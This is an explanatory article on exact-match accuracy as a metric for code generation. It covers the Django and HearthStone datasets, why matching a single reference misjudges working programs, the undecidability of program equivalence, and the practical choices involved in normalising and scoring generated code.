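# Exact-match accuracy as a measure of program synthesis, and its limits for judging whether code works

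## What exact-match accuracy measures, and the Django dataset

In program synthesis, a machine writes a program from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel et al., 2018) traces the field to 1969, when Waldinger and Lee used a theorem prover to build LISP programs from formal specifications. A formal specification is often as hard to write as the program, so later researchers turned to looser specifications, either a few inputs with their correct outputs or a sentence of English.

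Exact-match accuracy is a measure of how well a system writes programs from English descriptions. The test set pairs each description with one reference program, and the score is the percentage of the system's programs that are identical to their references.

In *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation*, Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues (2016) give the example of the English "convert timeout into an integer" paired with the Python `timeout = int(timeout)`. The line converts the value of `timeout`, perhaps the text "30", to a whole number and stores the result under the same name. A system gets the item right if it writes this line and wrong if it writes `timeout = float(timeout)`. The second answer deserves to be marked wrong because `float` produces a decimal number.

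Whether two programs are identical depends on what one compares. Comparing raw characters is strictest, since even a missing space counts as a difference. Tokens are the smallest meaningful pieces of code. The example has six (`timeout`, `=`, `int`, `(`, `timeout` and `)`), with or without spaces between them. A syntax tree is the structure that a parser builds from the tokens, here an assignment with the name `timeout` on the left and a call to the function `int` with the argument `timeout` on the right. An extra pair of brackets, as in `timeout = (int(timeout))`, adds two tokens but doesn't change the tree. Yin and Neubig (2017), in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation*, point out that a language's standard parser turns any well-formed program into its tree deterministically, and their system generates the tree first and then converts it to code. Normalisation means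 rewriting both programs into a common form before comparing them. It removes differences in layout, but not differences in which functions or expressions the programmer chose.

A program is functionally correct if it does what its specification requires, however its author wrote it. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) judges correctness by whether the code accurately captures the intent behind the English. Exact match does not test for this and does not involve running the program.

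The formula is short. With N test items, reference programs y₁ to y_N and generated programs ŷ₁ to ŷ_N, all after any stated normalisation,

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The indicator 𝟙[…] equals 1 when the two programs are the same and 0 when they differ, so M is the fraction of programs that match exactly. Papers usually multiply it by 100. There is no partial credit, so a program with one wrong variable name scores 0, the same as an empty program.

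Many papers call exact-match accuracy simply "accuracy", which can mislead readers. Yin and Neubig define accuracy as "the fraction of correctly generated examples" and explain only in a footnote that an example must match exactly to count as correct. Readers should therefore check whether a reported accuracy measures exact matches or programs that work.

### Django and HearthStone

The Django dataset was created for translating Python into English, the reverse of program synthesis. In *Learning to Generate Pseudo-Code from Source Code Using Statistical Machine Translation*, Oda, Fudaba and colleagues (2015) wanted to help beginners follow Python code. They hired one engineer to write an English line for each statement in code from Django, a Python framework for building web applications. Of the resulting 18,805 pairs, they used 16,000 for training, 1,000 for development (tuning a system's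 settings) and 1,805 for the final test. Ling and colleagues then used the same pairs and split to generate Python from English.

The English descriptions in the Django dataset follow the code closely. For the line `for p in parts[1:]:` the engineer wrote "for every p in parts without the first element". In *A Parallel Corpus of Python Functions and Documentation Strings*, Miceli Barone and Sennrich (2017) object that this is pseudo-code rather than natural language, and that it matches the Python so closely that the task becomes unusually easy. They had an interest in making this criticism because they were introducing a harder corpus of their own, but the example supports it. A high score on Django is therefore weak evidence that a system could handle the vaguer requests people usually make.

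The lines are also short, averaging 41.1 characters and 17.2 syntax-tree nodes by Yin and Neubig's count (the timeout line has 22 characters). Some are fragments, such as `for p in parts[1:]:`, which opens a loop that has no body.

In this early work, researchers most often paired Django with HearthStone, a dataset that Ling and colleagues built from an open-source Python version of the card game. Each of its 665 cards is a Python class. The system receives what is printed on the card, such as its name, cost and effect text, and has to write the whole class. Miceli Barone and Sennrich note that much of that code is boilerplate that hardly changes from card to card. The difficulty is in the few lines that carry out the effect. The averages below are Yin and Neubig's; Ling and colleagues give a slightly lower average length for HearthStone programs, 352 characters.

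| | Django | HearthStone |
|---|---|---|
| One item | a line of Python | a Python class for one card |
| Training / development / test items | 16,000 / 1,000 / 1,805 | 533 / 66 / 66 |
| Average tokens in the description | 14.3 | 39.1 |
| Average characters of code | 41.1 | 360.3 |
| Average syntax-tree nodes | 17.2 | 136.6 |
| Weight of one test item in M | 0.055 points | 1.5 points |

An all-or-nothing score depends heavily on length. Suppose, unrealistically, that a system gets each node of a tree right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It would reproduce about 71% of 17-node trees (0.98¹⁷) but only about 6% of 137-node trees (0.98¹³⁷). Because the same accuracy per node can give such different values of M, a low score on HearthStone and a high one on Django need not mean that the system is worse at card code than at web code. The HearthStone test set is also so small that a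 single card changes the score by about 1.5 percentage points.

In today's coding benchmarks, "Django" usually refers to a different task, repairing the framework's own code. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of the 500 issue-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified come from the Django project.

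### Matching and working

A generated program either matches the reference or does not, and it either works or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | The program works | The program does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical to the reference** | counted as right, correctly | **false positive**: counted as right, but wrong |
| **Different from the reference** | **false negative**: counted as wrong, but right | counted as wrong, correctly |

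Yin and Neubig give an example of a false negative from their own system. The description has `i` run over the integers from 0 up to the length of `result`. The reference is `for i in range(len(result)):` and the system generated `for i in range(0, len(result)):`. Python's `range` starts at 0 by default, so the two loops do the same thing, but the output scored 0.

Their list also includes a failure that was correctly scored 0. For `for p in parts[1:]:` the system wrote `for p in p[1:]:`, which slices the wrong variable. This broken loop differs from its reference by only one name, while the working loop differs by two tokens, the `0` and the comma. Closeness to the reference is therefore a poor guide to whether a near miss works, and one has to look at what the differing tokens do.

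False positives are rarer. A program that matches is the same as the reference, so it can only be wrong if the reference is wrong or if careless normalisation has erased a difference that mattered. One Django item comes close. The description specifies a function that takes `n` and returns the result of the boolean expression "n not equal to 1", and the reference is `self.plural = lambda n: int(n!=1)`. The description doesn't mention `int`, which converts true and false into 1 and 0. A system that followed the description literally would leave it out and score 0, while one that had learned to add it from other Django code would score 1. The harm here is slight, since Python treats `True` as equal to 1, but if a reference had a real bug, a system would likewise have to reproduce it to score 1.

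False positives raise M, and how often they occur depends on how carefully the dataset's makers chose and described their references. M is lowered by false negatives, which depend on how many acceptable ways there are to write each program and how often a system picks one that the makers did not store. If the references are sound, M can only understate the share of working programs. The size of the understatement has to be measured separately because it can't be determined from M alone.

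Bunel and colleagues use the term "program aliasing" to mean that many different programs can satisfy the same specification. Their example uses Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves about a grid, and the specification is a single pair of grids, before and after. One program repeats "put down a marker, move, turn left" four times. The other repeats the same three steps for as long as the robot's square has no marker. Starting from an empty grid, the robot walks round a small square and returns to its first marker after four repetitions, so both programs stop there with the same result. Bunel and colleagues were worried about training, where a system that learns to imitate one program is penalized for producing the other, and exact match applies the same penalty in scoring.

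The two programs behave differently if the robot's first square already has a marker. The second program then does nothing, while the first still sends the robot round. Aliasing is therefore broader than functional equivalence, which requires two programs to behave the same way on every allowed input. A program can be correct under a loose specification without being equivalent to the reference.

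Longer programs leave more room for aliasing. The HearthStone card Divine Favor lets a player draw cards until they hold as many as their opponent. The reference code calculates the difference between the two hand sizes and draws that many cards. Ling and colleagues remark that a loop that draws until the hands are equal would work as well, but that version would get no credit under exact match.

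### Why no algorithm can settle equivalence

One fix would be to replace "identical" in the formula with "equivalent", but no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) defines two programs as equivalent if, for every input, either both halt with the same output or both run forever.

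For any program A and input n, there is a program P that ignores its own input, runs A on n, and then returns 1. A second program, Q, returns 1 immediately. P and Q are equivalent exactly when A halts on n, because otherwise P never returns. A universal equivalence checker could therefore determine whether A halts on n by comparing P and Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every A and n, so no universal equivalence checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. This means that no algorithm can generally decide whether a program meets a given specification.

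Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that even when two programs are known to differ, no algorithm can always find an input that exposes the difference. If both programs halt on some input with different outputs, a long enough search will find such an input. The search can fail when, on every input where the programs differ, one halts and the other never does.

This limit applies to general methods, and many particular cases can still be settled. Anyone who knows Python can see that the two `range` loops agree. Computers can check some pairs too. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), for instance, has language models prove program pairs equivalent in a format that an automatic solver can verify, with 100 equivalent pairs for each programming language. Such proofs are harder in Python because the language is defined by a manual and a working implementation, with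 no formal account of what each construct means. The meaning of a line also depends on the code around it. If an earlier line has given the name `range` to another function, the two loops may no longer agree.

Even a perfect equivalence checker could only establish that a program is equivalent to the reference. It could not establish that the reference does what the writer of the English description intended, and English is often too vague to settle that. Naik therefore treats the available measures as practical substitutes for functional correctness. Some compare the program with a reference, by exact match or by a softer measure of overlap such as BLEU. Others involve running the program on test cases, with results usually reported as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes them all. Both kinds of check are incomplete, because exact match uses only one of the many programs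 that might be right and a test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might receive.

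## When one reference program is enough, and why Django was scored this way

Oda and colleagues collected the Django pairs to generate English from Python, so they scored English. They compared each generated description with the engineer's using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. For a smaller Japanese dataset, they also asked five programmers to grade the generated descriptions and 14 students to read code with and without them. None of this involved running Django, and the dataset contains only lines of code and their descriptions, without tests. Anyone who later used it to score generated Python could only compare each generated line with one correct line.

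Two decisions by Django's creators happened to suit exact match. They treated pseudo-code as a line-by-line translation, which they called "a convenient first step" towards using machine translation, so every item is a single short statement. They also wanted the English to describe the code completely, unlike comments for experienced engineers, which summarise and omit details. When the task is to generate code from the English, such a complete description is close to a full specification of the line.

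### The no-editing argument

When Ling and colleagues reversed the task, they adopted exact match as a typical metric because it shows roughly how many outputs people can use "without further human post-editing", translators' term for correcting a machine's draft. Their full system matched 62.3% of the Django references, or about 1,125 of the 1,805 test lines. A programmer who wanted the code Django actually contains could have used those lines unchanged.

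A line that matches the reference needs no editing, but some lines that don't match need none either, such as the loop over `range(0, len(result))`. The score also doesn't measure how much editing the other lines need. A line with one wrong name, which takes seconds to fix, scores the same as an unrelated line that has to be rewritten. Ling and colleagues raise both problems, and they also report BLEU because of the second.

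Another limit, which they don't mention, is that a programmer in real use has no reference, and so can't tell which 62% of the lines are good without reading all of them. Exact match may indicate how much editing a system saves, but the programmer still has to check the code.

### What semantic parsing contributed

Yin and Neubig justify the measure differently, calling accuracy "standard in semantic parsing". Semantic parsing translates sentences into a formal language that a computer can execute, often a database query language. In GEO, a dataset of 880 questions about US geography, the question "what is the population of the state with the largest area?" is paired with the query `(population:i (argmax $0 (state:t $0) (area:i $0)))`. The inner part finds the state with the largest area, and the outer part looks up its population. Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with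 Neural Attention*, define accuracy on such data as the proportion of sentences that a system translates into the reference query.

Matching is more reasonable for these queries than for Python, because the query language offers fewer choices. The grammar for such queries in Rabinovich, Stern and Klein's *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* (2017) has only 17 kinds of expression. In ATIS, a dataset of flight requests, "dallas to san francisco leaving after 4 in the afternoon please" becomes a query with three conditions joined by `and`. The conditions can be written in six orders that all return the same flights, but strict matching would still accept only one. Rabinovich and colleagues therefore put the parts of every `and` and `or` into a fixed order before comparing, as Dong and Lapata's published code does.

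The tradition was also less uniform than Yin and Neubig's phrase suggests. Some semantic parsers produce an answer but no query. Dong and Lapata list these systems in the same tables as the others, under the same heading "accuracy", although for these systems it means the percentage of right answers. Rabinovich and colleagues compare the two kinds of figure on JOBS, a dataset of questions about job listings. They report 92.9% exact match against a previous record of 90.7% right answers, a gap of three of the 140 test questions. The mismatch probably doesn't undermine their claim, because a query identical to a correct reference also returns the right answer, so their system would have scored at least as well on answers.

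Researchers had long scored systems by their answers. In *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, Zelle and Mooney (1996) trained a system to turn sentences directly into executable queries and evaluated it in a complete database application for US geography. *Acquiring Word-Meaning Mappings for Natural Language Interfaces* (2011) describes the procedure for 250 geography questions and a database of about 800 facts. Evaluators run the generated query and the correct query on the database and record how often the answers match.

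Under this procedure all six versions of the flight query count as right without any normalisation. However, it can also count a wrong query as right. For example, a query for the population of the northernmost state would return the same number as the GEO query above, because Alaska is both the largest state and the northernmost.

### Why researchers did not run the code

Ling and colleagues knew about this alternative. They cite Zelle and Mooney's work as an example of a task where running the query solves the problem of correct code that differs from the reference. They leave adapting this approach to their own tasks for future work.

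A GEO query is easy to check by running it, because the database is fixed and the result can be compared directly with the correct answer. A Django line rarely comes with the code it needs to run. The line `localedir = os.path.join(app_config.path, 'locale')` runs only if `os` has been imported and there is an object called `app_config` with a `path`. The line `return ''.join(force_text(s) for s in strings)` is an error outside a function, and it also needs `force_text` and `strings` to be defined. The line `for p in parts[1:]:` can't run without a body. To score the 1,805 test lines by running them, someone would have had to write the surrounding code for each one and decide which effects to check, since an assignment or the opening of a loop returns nothing.

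The reason Ling and colleagues give is that cards can have conditional or random effects, which "cannot be simply validated by running the code". One of their examples is a card that lets a player draw only if they have no cards. A single run exercises only one branch, so a tester needs one game with an empty hand and another with cards in hand. Their other example is a card that puts a random card in the player's hand. Two correct programs can then give different results, and so can two runs of the same program.

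A tester can overcome both obstacles by setting up two games and removing the randomness. For example, the card Brawl destroys all minions except one at random, and its reference code picks the survivor by calling `game.random_choice`. A test could replace that function with one that always picks the first minion. But this takes work for every card, and Rabinovich and colleagues point out that it also means connecting the generated code to the game engine. They call functional equivalence "the actual metric of interest" but still report exact match and measures of overlap.

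Scoring Django by exact match was normal practice at the time. In *Evaluation*, a set of university course slides on code generation, Fried (2025) describes most pre-2020 work as using short snippets and scoring them by BLEU or exact match. He also says that random outputs and web requests make checking difficult even in newer benchmarks that run the code.

### How much of a Django line the description fixes

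Exact match is a fair substitute for missing tests only if the description leaves few good ways to write the line. This is true for much of Django. The three examples below come from Yin and Neubig, with the first description slightly reworded.

| English description | Reference line | Names the English leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| join app_config.path and the string 'locale' into a file path and assign it to localedir | `localedir = os.path.join(app_config.path, 'locale')` | `os.path` |
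| activate is a lambda function which returns None for any argument x | `activate = lambda x: None` | none |
| if elt is an instance of Choice or NonCapture classes | `if isinstance(elt, (Choice, NonCapture)):` | `isinstance` |

The second description even specifies two points of style, that the function is a lambda (a one-line function) and that its argument is called `x`. In another item, the system must call `blankout` with the arguments `t.contents` and `'B'` and write the result to `out`. The reference is `out.write(blankout(t.contents, 'B'))`, and every name and the one piece of quoted text in it come from the English description. A programmer might prefer to store the result of `blankout` in a variable first, but the one-line format doesn't allow that.

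Results from the systems themselves also support this. Ling and colleagues' system can copy words from the description into the code, and without copying its Django score fell from 62.3% to 40.8%. Yin and Neubig's score more than halved when they removed copying from their system. These experiments measure how hard rare names are for a neural network, so they are only indirect evidence about the number of acceptable answers. Still, copying can help this much only if the description contains the names. Ling and colleagues also remark that the order of the English mostly follows the order of the code, which helps explain why an ordinary phrase-by-phrase translation system matched 31.5% of the lines.

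Some freedom remains, since the third line in the table could also be `if isinstance(elt, Choice) or isinstance(elt, NonCapture):`, which does the same thing and would score 0. The wording of the description matters too. Oda and colleagues point out that one could describe `if x % 2 == 0:` as either "if x is divisible by 2" or "if x is an even number". The first wording suggests the remainder operator `%` and a comparison with zero, while the second describes only the result, so a programmer might just as naturally write `if not x % 2:`.

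How much this freedom affects the score also depends on the system. The systems in these comparisons learned from 16,000 other lines of Django, so they could pick up the project's habits as well as Python. This may partly explain why Yin and Neubig found that only around 2% of the failed outputs they sampled and read by hand were equivalent to the reference. A system trained on other code would have other habits, and comparing its output with a single reference would probably mark more of its working lines wrong.

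### Where one reference is not enough

HearthStone card descriptions leave far more of the code unspecified than Django's descriptions do. Yin and Neubig's averages work out to about 9.2 characters of code per token of description for HearthStone, compared with about 2.9 for Django.

In the reference code for Brawl, the programmer lists the player's own minions before the opponent's, and calls the list `minions` and the spared minion `survivor`. The card's text, "Destroy all minions except one (chosen randomly)", doesn't indicate the name `survivor` or whose minions come first. The references don't follow a consistent rule either. For Hellfire, which damages all characters, the reference starts with the opponent's minions and calls the list `targets`. A system therefore can't tell from a card's text which order and names its reference uses. If its program for Brawl matched the reference except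 for using `winner` instead of `survivor`, the card would play identically but the program would score zero.

Ling and colleagues tested their system and five baselines on Django, HearthStone and a third dataset of Magic the Gathering cards, which are written in Java and average 1,080 characters. The retrieval baseline returns the code of the training item with the most similar description. Two other baselines are conventional translation systems, and two are standard neural networks. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

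| | Magic (664 test cards) | HearthStone (66 test cards) | Django (1,805 test lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| Phrase-based translation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Hierarchical translation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Neural network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| Neural network with attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| Ling and colleagues' full system | 4.8 | 4.5 | 62.3 |
| The same system without copying | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.8 |

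The 4.5% on HearthStone is three of 66 cards. The five baselines that scored zero there also scored zero on the 664 Magic cards, so bad luck on a small test set is an unlikely explanation. Retrieval can only return code from the training data, so its 14.7% on Django means that at least about 265 of the test lines also appear there.

The zeros seem more likely to come from broken programs than from exact match rejecting working cards, since Yin and Neubig attributed the failed cards they read from their own system to partly implemented effects. But the zeros also show that exact match could not distinguish between the weaker systems. On HearthStone, retrieval had a BLEU score of 62.5 and the plain neural network 28.5, and both scored 0.0 on exact match.

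The few matches were mostly cards similar to one in the training data. Ling and colleagues' system got Madder Bomber right because its training data included Mad Bomber, which has the same effect but deals 3 damage instead of 6. Rabinovich and colleagues, who later matched 22.7% of the HearthStone references (15 cards), found a similar pattern. Their system was almost always right on cards with minimal descriptions, where the task is to put the correct values into a standard class, and did worst on cards with loops and variables of their own. One reference is probably enough for the simple cards, so a single judgment about the whole dataset would be too crude.

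### Testing the condition with people

Giving a description to several people also tests directly whether it leads to a single program. This has been possible for IFTTT, a dataset of small "if this, then that" rules that users wrote for an automation website. One user described a rule as "Turn on heater when temperature drops below 58 degree". The reference program takes the temperature from a weather service and switches on a particular brand of smart plug. Another user might choose a home thermostat and a different plug, which would also fit the description.

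Dong and Lapata report that predicted rules almost never match these references exactly. Following the dataset's creators, they instead scored parts of each rule, including whether a system chose the right services and the right functions within them. The creators had also identified the rules that at least three people could independently reproduce from the description. Dong and Lapata's better system chose services and functions correctly for 40.1% of the rules with English descriptions, 51.4% when unintelligible ones were excluded, and 78.4% of those that at least three people had reproduced.

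Part of that rise must come from the rules being easier, because people are more likely to agree on common, simple ones. Even the retrieval baseline rose, from 20.2% to 32.3%. But a system can hardly do well on items where people can't recover the reference either. The reproducible set contains only 758 of the 4,294 rules in the full test set, so most rules had no such evidence that one reference was enough.

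### Questions to ask of any dataset

- **How tightly does the description fix the code?** Take twenty or thirty items, hide the references, and have two or three programmers write the code from the English. If they often write different programs that all work, one reference is too few. A quicker check is to list the names in each reference that don't appear in its description. Standard functions such as `isinstance` are no great worry, because most programmers would choose them anyway, but the private names of variables are.
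- **How long is the code?** Every extra statement brings new choices of order, naming and structure. If lengths vary a lot, it's worth looking at the short and long items separately.
- **Can the code run?** If the inputs and surroundings are available, comparing results gives credit to correct alternatives that exact match rejects. Exact match is easier to defend where someone would have to build those surroundings by hand for each item.
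- **Does the exact text matter?** If other files read `self.plural`, a line that stores the right value under `self.is_plural` will break them, and a score of 0 is fair. The same goes for a project that insists on one way of writing things, where a reviewer would send the alternative back. A different name for a variable that nothing else uses does no harm, and marking it wrong tells the user nothing about whether the code works.

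## Computing the score step by step

A script that computes exact-match accuracy needs only a few lines, but some choices in it can change the result by several percentage points. The pseudocode below follows the same order of steps as Yin and Neubig's system, with the comparison written out in full.

```text
matches = 0
for each (description, reference) in the test set:
    text, strings = hide_quoted_strings(description)
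    candidate = the system's best program for text
    candidate = restore_quoted_strings(candidate, strings)
    if candidate parses and normalise(candidate) == normalise(reference):
        matches = matches + 1
M = 100 * matches / number of items in the test set

normalise(code):
    code = complete_header(code)    # "for p in parts[1:]:" gets a dummy body
    tree = parse(code)              # spacing and redundant brackets disappear
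    return print_as_code(tree)      # one standard layout for every program
```

### Preparing the description

Django descriptions often quote text that must appear in the code. One contains the phrase "verbose_name is a string 'cache entry'". Yin and Neubig find such strings with a regular expression (a text pattern) and replace each one with a numbered placeholder, such as `STR_0`. Their system then only has to write `verbose_name = 'STR_0'`, and a later step puts `cache entry` back.

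This makes practical sense because the network has a limited vocabulary, and every word that occurs fewer than three times is replaced by the same "unknown word" marker. Many quoted strings are labels or messages that occur only once. Ordinary software can also copy a string out of a request perfectly, so a real tool could use the same method.

With placeholders, however, the score no longer measures whether the system can reproduce a string. One Django description quotes a help message that begins "Nominates a database to print the SQL for", and a system without placeholders would have to get every word of that message right for its output to count as a match. If one system uses placeholders and another doesn't, part of the gap between their scores may come from how the data was prepared.

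The system still has to put the placeholder in the right place. One description asks for the result of `get_language`, split by `'-'`, with the first element stored in `base_lang`. The reference is `base_lang = get_language().split('-')[0]`, but Yin and Neubig's system wrote `base_lang = get_language().split()[0]`. This line correctly scores 0, because without the hyphen Python splits at spaces, so "en-gb" stays whole instead of becoming "en".

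In *The impact of lexical and grammatical processing on generating code*, Beau and Crabbé (2022) replace names as well as strings. For example, they turn a request to create a list `done` from the list `[a, b, c, d]` and a variable `x` into a request about `var_0`, `lst_0` and `var_1`. The system writes code with the substitute names, and a final step restores the originals. They single out this substitution as an important part of current systems.

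That example comes from CoNaLa, a dataset of programmers' questions whose descriptions put such names in quotation marks. Django's descriptions don't mark variable names, so Beau and Crabbé found them by comparing each description with its code. This is harmless in training, but on a test item the code is the reference answer, and replacing only the words that appear in it reveals which words the system will need. A system trained on substituted text would normally need the same substitution at test time, so anyone using this method should check how the test descriptions were prepared.

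Preprocessing errors can also lower a system's score. Yin and Neubig examined 100 failed Django outputs and attributed 5% of the failures to preprocessing. Their system failed on 28.4% of the test lines, so these errors lowered its accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, a rough estimate based on about five cases.

### Completing lines that do not parse alone

Python's parser rejects many Django lines because they are only the opening of a larger statement, so a scorer that uses syntax trees has to complete them first. It can add `pass`, Python's do-nothing statement, as the missing body, and some lines also need code before them.

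| Django line | Add before it | Add after it |
|---|---|---|
| `for p in parts[1:]:` | nothing | `pass` |
| `else:` | `if True: pass` | `pass` |
| `elif msg and visible_issue_count:` | `if True: pass` | `pass` |
| `except ValidationError:` | `try: pass` | `pass` |
| `try:` | nothing | `pass`, then `except: pass` |

A line such as `return False` needs no help, because the parser accepts it even outside a function.

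Work with TranX, the successor to Yin and Neubig's first system, follows the same pattern, completing the header `if six.PY3:` to `if six.PY3: pass`. The scorer should choose the completion from each program's own first word, so that a reference starting with `if` and an output starting with `elif` get different completions and remain different. A very small drawback of completion is that an output of `if six.PY3: pass` will match a reference that is only the header, even though the extra `pass` would get in the way if someone pasted the line into Django.

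The Python version also matters, because some lines, such as `print x`, parse in Python 2 but not in Python 3. Yin's GitHub instructions for *TranX* list Django among the datasets that work only with Python 2.7, whereas Beau and Crabbé ran all their experiments, including those on Django, in Python 3.7. A scorer should therefore parse every reference before scoring any system. If a reference fails to parse, no generated program can match it by tree, however good the system is.

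### Comparing text or trees

After parsing, one can compare the trees themselves or print both as code and compare the text. Yin and Neubig print their system's trees with the library astor, whose `to_source` function converts a tree back into Python source code, according to its documentation. Python 3.9 added a built-in function for the same job, `ast.unparse` (issue report *Converting AST to text*).

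Snyk's *How to use the astor.to_source function in astor*, a collection of excerpts from public projects, includes an example of the text method. It comes from a script in the treelstm-code-generation project that prepares pairs of descriptions and code. The script puts each line into a standard form, replaces its strings with placeholders and parses it into the project's own kind of tree. It then converts that tree back to a Python tree and prints it with `to_source`. It prints the tree of the original line in the same way and raises an error if the two texts differ. The script does this to check the conversion, but a scorer can make the same comparison to score a system.

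The scorer should print both programs with the same tool. The reference `int(n!=1)` has no spaces around `!=`, but printing tools usually add them, so comparing printed output with the untouched reference would mark a matching program wrong because of spacing alone. The same problem arises with copies of the Django data that store code as separated tokens, such as `value = force_text ( value )`.

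Comparing text and comparing trees should almost always give the same result when both trees come from Python's parser. The results can differ when a system builds its own trees. Yin and Neubig's system, for example, can copy a dotted name such as `self.makekey` whole or in parts. A generated tree that stored `self.makekey` as a single name would differ from the parser's tree, where `makekey` is an attribute of `self`, but both would print as the same code. Text comparison is fairer here because the user sees only the printed code. Parsing the printed code before comparing trees gives the same result as text comparison.

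An easy mistake in Python is to compare syntax trees with `==`. `ast.parse("x") == ast.parse("x")` is false because `==` checks only whether the two trees are the same object in memory, so a scorer that compares trees this way would report 0%. It should compare the full text that `ast.dump` returns for each tree.

The other mistake raises the score. The script in Snyk's collection stores `None`, Python's empty value, when a line fails to parse or convert. If a scorer did this for both references and candidates, an unparseable candidate would count as a match for an unparseable reference, because `None == None` is true. The pseudocode avoids this by requiring the candidate to parse.

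### How far to normalise

Each further step of normalisation accepts more programs. The table shows the effect on six versions of one line, whose reference is `self.plural = lambda n: int(n!=1)`. Every candidate starts with `self.plural =`, which the table leaves out.

| Candidate | Raw text | Tokens | Trees | Trees with parameters renamed | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lambda n: int(n!=1)` | match | match | match | match | yes |
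| `lambda n: int(n != 1)` | no | match | match | match | yes |
| `lambda n: (int(n != 1))` | no | no | match | match | yes |
| `lambda m: int(m != 1)` | no | no | no | match | yes |
| `lambda n: int(not n == 1)` | no | no | no | no | yes |
| `lambda n: len(n)` | no | no | no | no | no |

If the scorer compares tokens, spaces around `!=` don't affect the score. This requires a Python tokeniser, because splitting the text at spaces would make `n!=1` one piece and `n != 1` three.

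Comparing trees also eliminates mismatches caused by the redundant brackets or by the choice between `'B'` and `"B"`. Two complete programs with the same tree do the same thing, so comparing trees instead of raw text adds practically no false positives. The only differences it misses are stylistic, which might matter in a project with strict formatting rules. Trees are therefore the natural default for most purposes.

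Renaming is riskier. The name `n` in the reference belongs to the lambda, so the scorer can change it to a standard name throughout and do the same with `m` in the candidate, which makes the two functions match. They are interchangeable as long as other code passes the argument by position, but a call that names the argument, such as `self.plural(n=3)`, would fail with the `m` version. The description also asks for "an argument n", so a strict reader could say that the candidate ignored an instruction.

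A scorer that renamed every variable would accept `for p in items[1:]:` in place of `for p in parts[1:]:`, even though `items` is the wrong list. Even the loop variable `p` isn't safe to rename on Django, because the lines that use it come later in the file and aren't part of the item. A cautious rule renames only variables whose scope is entirely within the line, such as a lambda's parameter.

The candidate with `not n == 1` returns the same result as the reference for every number `n`, but its tree contains a negation and an equality test where the reference has a single inequality test. Standardizing layout and names won't make the trees match. One could add a rule that turns `not a == b` into `a != b`, but that rule depends on what the code means, and the two expressions can behave differently because a Python class can define `==` and `!=` separately.

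The last candidate is what Yin and Neubig's system wrote. It uses `len`, which gives the length of a list or string and raises an error on a number. This candidate and the working one above it both fail in every column, so their scores are the same.

### Rules that depend on what the code does

Some scorers go beyond comparing syntax and accept certain rewrites that their designers consider safe. *Program Generation from Diverse Video Demonstrations* (Manchin, Sherrah and colleagues, 2023) reports results with and without such rules. Its system takes 25 videos of an agent in ViZDoom, a virtual environment, and generates the program the agent was following. The programs use a small language of actions, observations, loops and if/else statements. "Exact" accuracy requires the generated program to be the same as the reference. "Aliased" accuracy also accepts variants that fixed rules can produce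 from the reference, for example by writing out a repeated action instead of using a repeat statement.

| System | Exact | Aliased | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| demo2program | 53.2 | 62.5 | 9.3 |
| watch-reason-code | 55.8 | 63.4 | 7.6 |
| PLANS | 58.8 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
| Manchin and colleagues' system | 64.1 | 73.2 | 9.1 |

The 9.1 points in the last row amount to about 730 of the 8,000 test programs, which changed from wrong to right without any change to the system. The gain differs between systems, so the choice of rules also affects comparisons. Manchin and colleagues' lead over PLANS grows from 5.3 points to 7.7.

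Such rules are easier to write for a small language than for Python. Sorting the conditions joined by `and` is safe in the ATIS flight queries, but Python evaluates conditions from left to right and stops once the result is known. `if user and user.is_active:` works when `user` is empty because Python never reaches the second condition. With the conditions swapped, Python looks for `is_active` on an empty value and raises an error. Order also matters in assignments such as `name = nickname or username`, which uses the username only if the nickname is empty. Swapping the two gives the username priority. A scorer that sorted these clauses would produce false positives.

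Default arguments raise a similar problem. A rule could delete the unnecessary 0 from `range(0, len(result))`. Yin and Neubig found that the working programs among the failures they read differed from their references only in parameter names or in whether they included default values. Rules for these two cases would therefore be the most useful to add for a system like theirs. But to delete default values, the scorer needs a record of each function's defaults. These are easy to look up for Python's own functions, but those for a method such as `self.makekey` are defined elsewhere in Django, in code the item doesn't include.

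### Failed outputs and multiple answers

A system that writes code token by token can produce code that doesn't parse. Such an output should score 0 and stay in the total. Yin and Neubig report that 10.9% of the trees that Dong and Lapata's system generated for Django, and 21.2% of those for HearthStone, broke the grammar and so could yield empty code. Suppose a system matches 30% of all test lines and produces unparseable code for 10.9%. Leaving the unparseable outputs out of the total would raise its score to 33.7%, even though it matched no more lines. The higher figure is defensible as a measure of how often the system's valid programs match, but it needs its own label.

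Another option is to skip outputs that aren't valid code. Yin and Neubig tested this on a standard translation network by taking the most probable valid Python output from its five best. The score didn't improve significantly, which suggests that bad syntax was rarely the only thing wrong with that system's invalid outputs.

Their own system always produces valid trees. It uses beam search, keeping the 15 most probable partial programs at each step and extending them. The scorer looks only at the most probable complete program. Counting an item as right if any of the 15 matched would give a score at least as high. This score would help someone trying to improve the system's ranking of candidates, because it shows whether the system can find the reference at all. But it would overstate what a user gets, because the user has no reference to help them pick the right program from the list.

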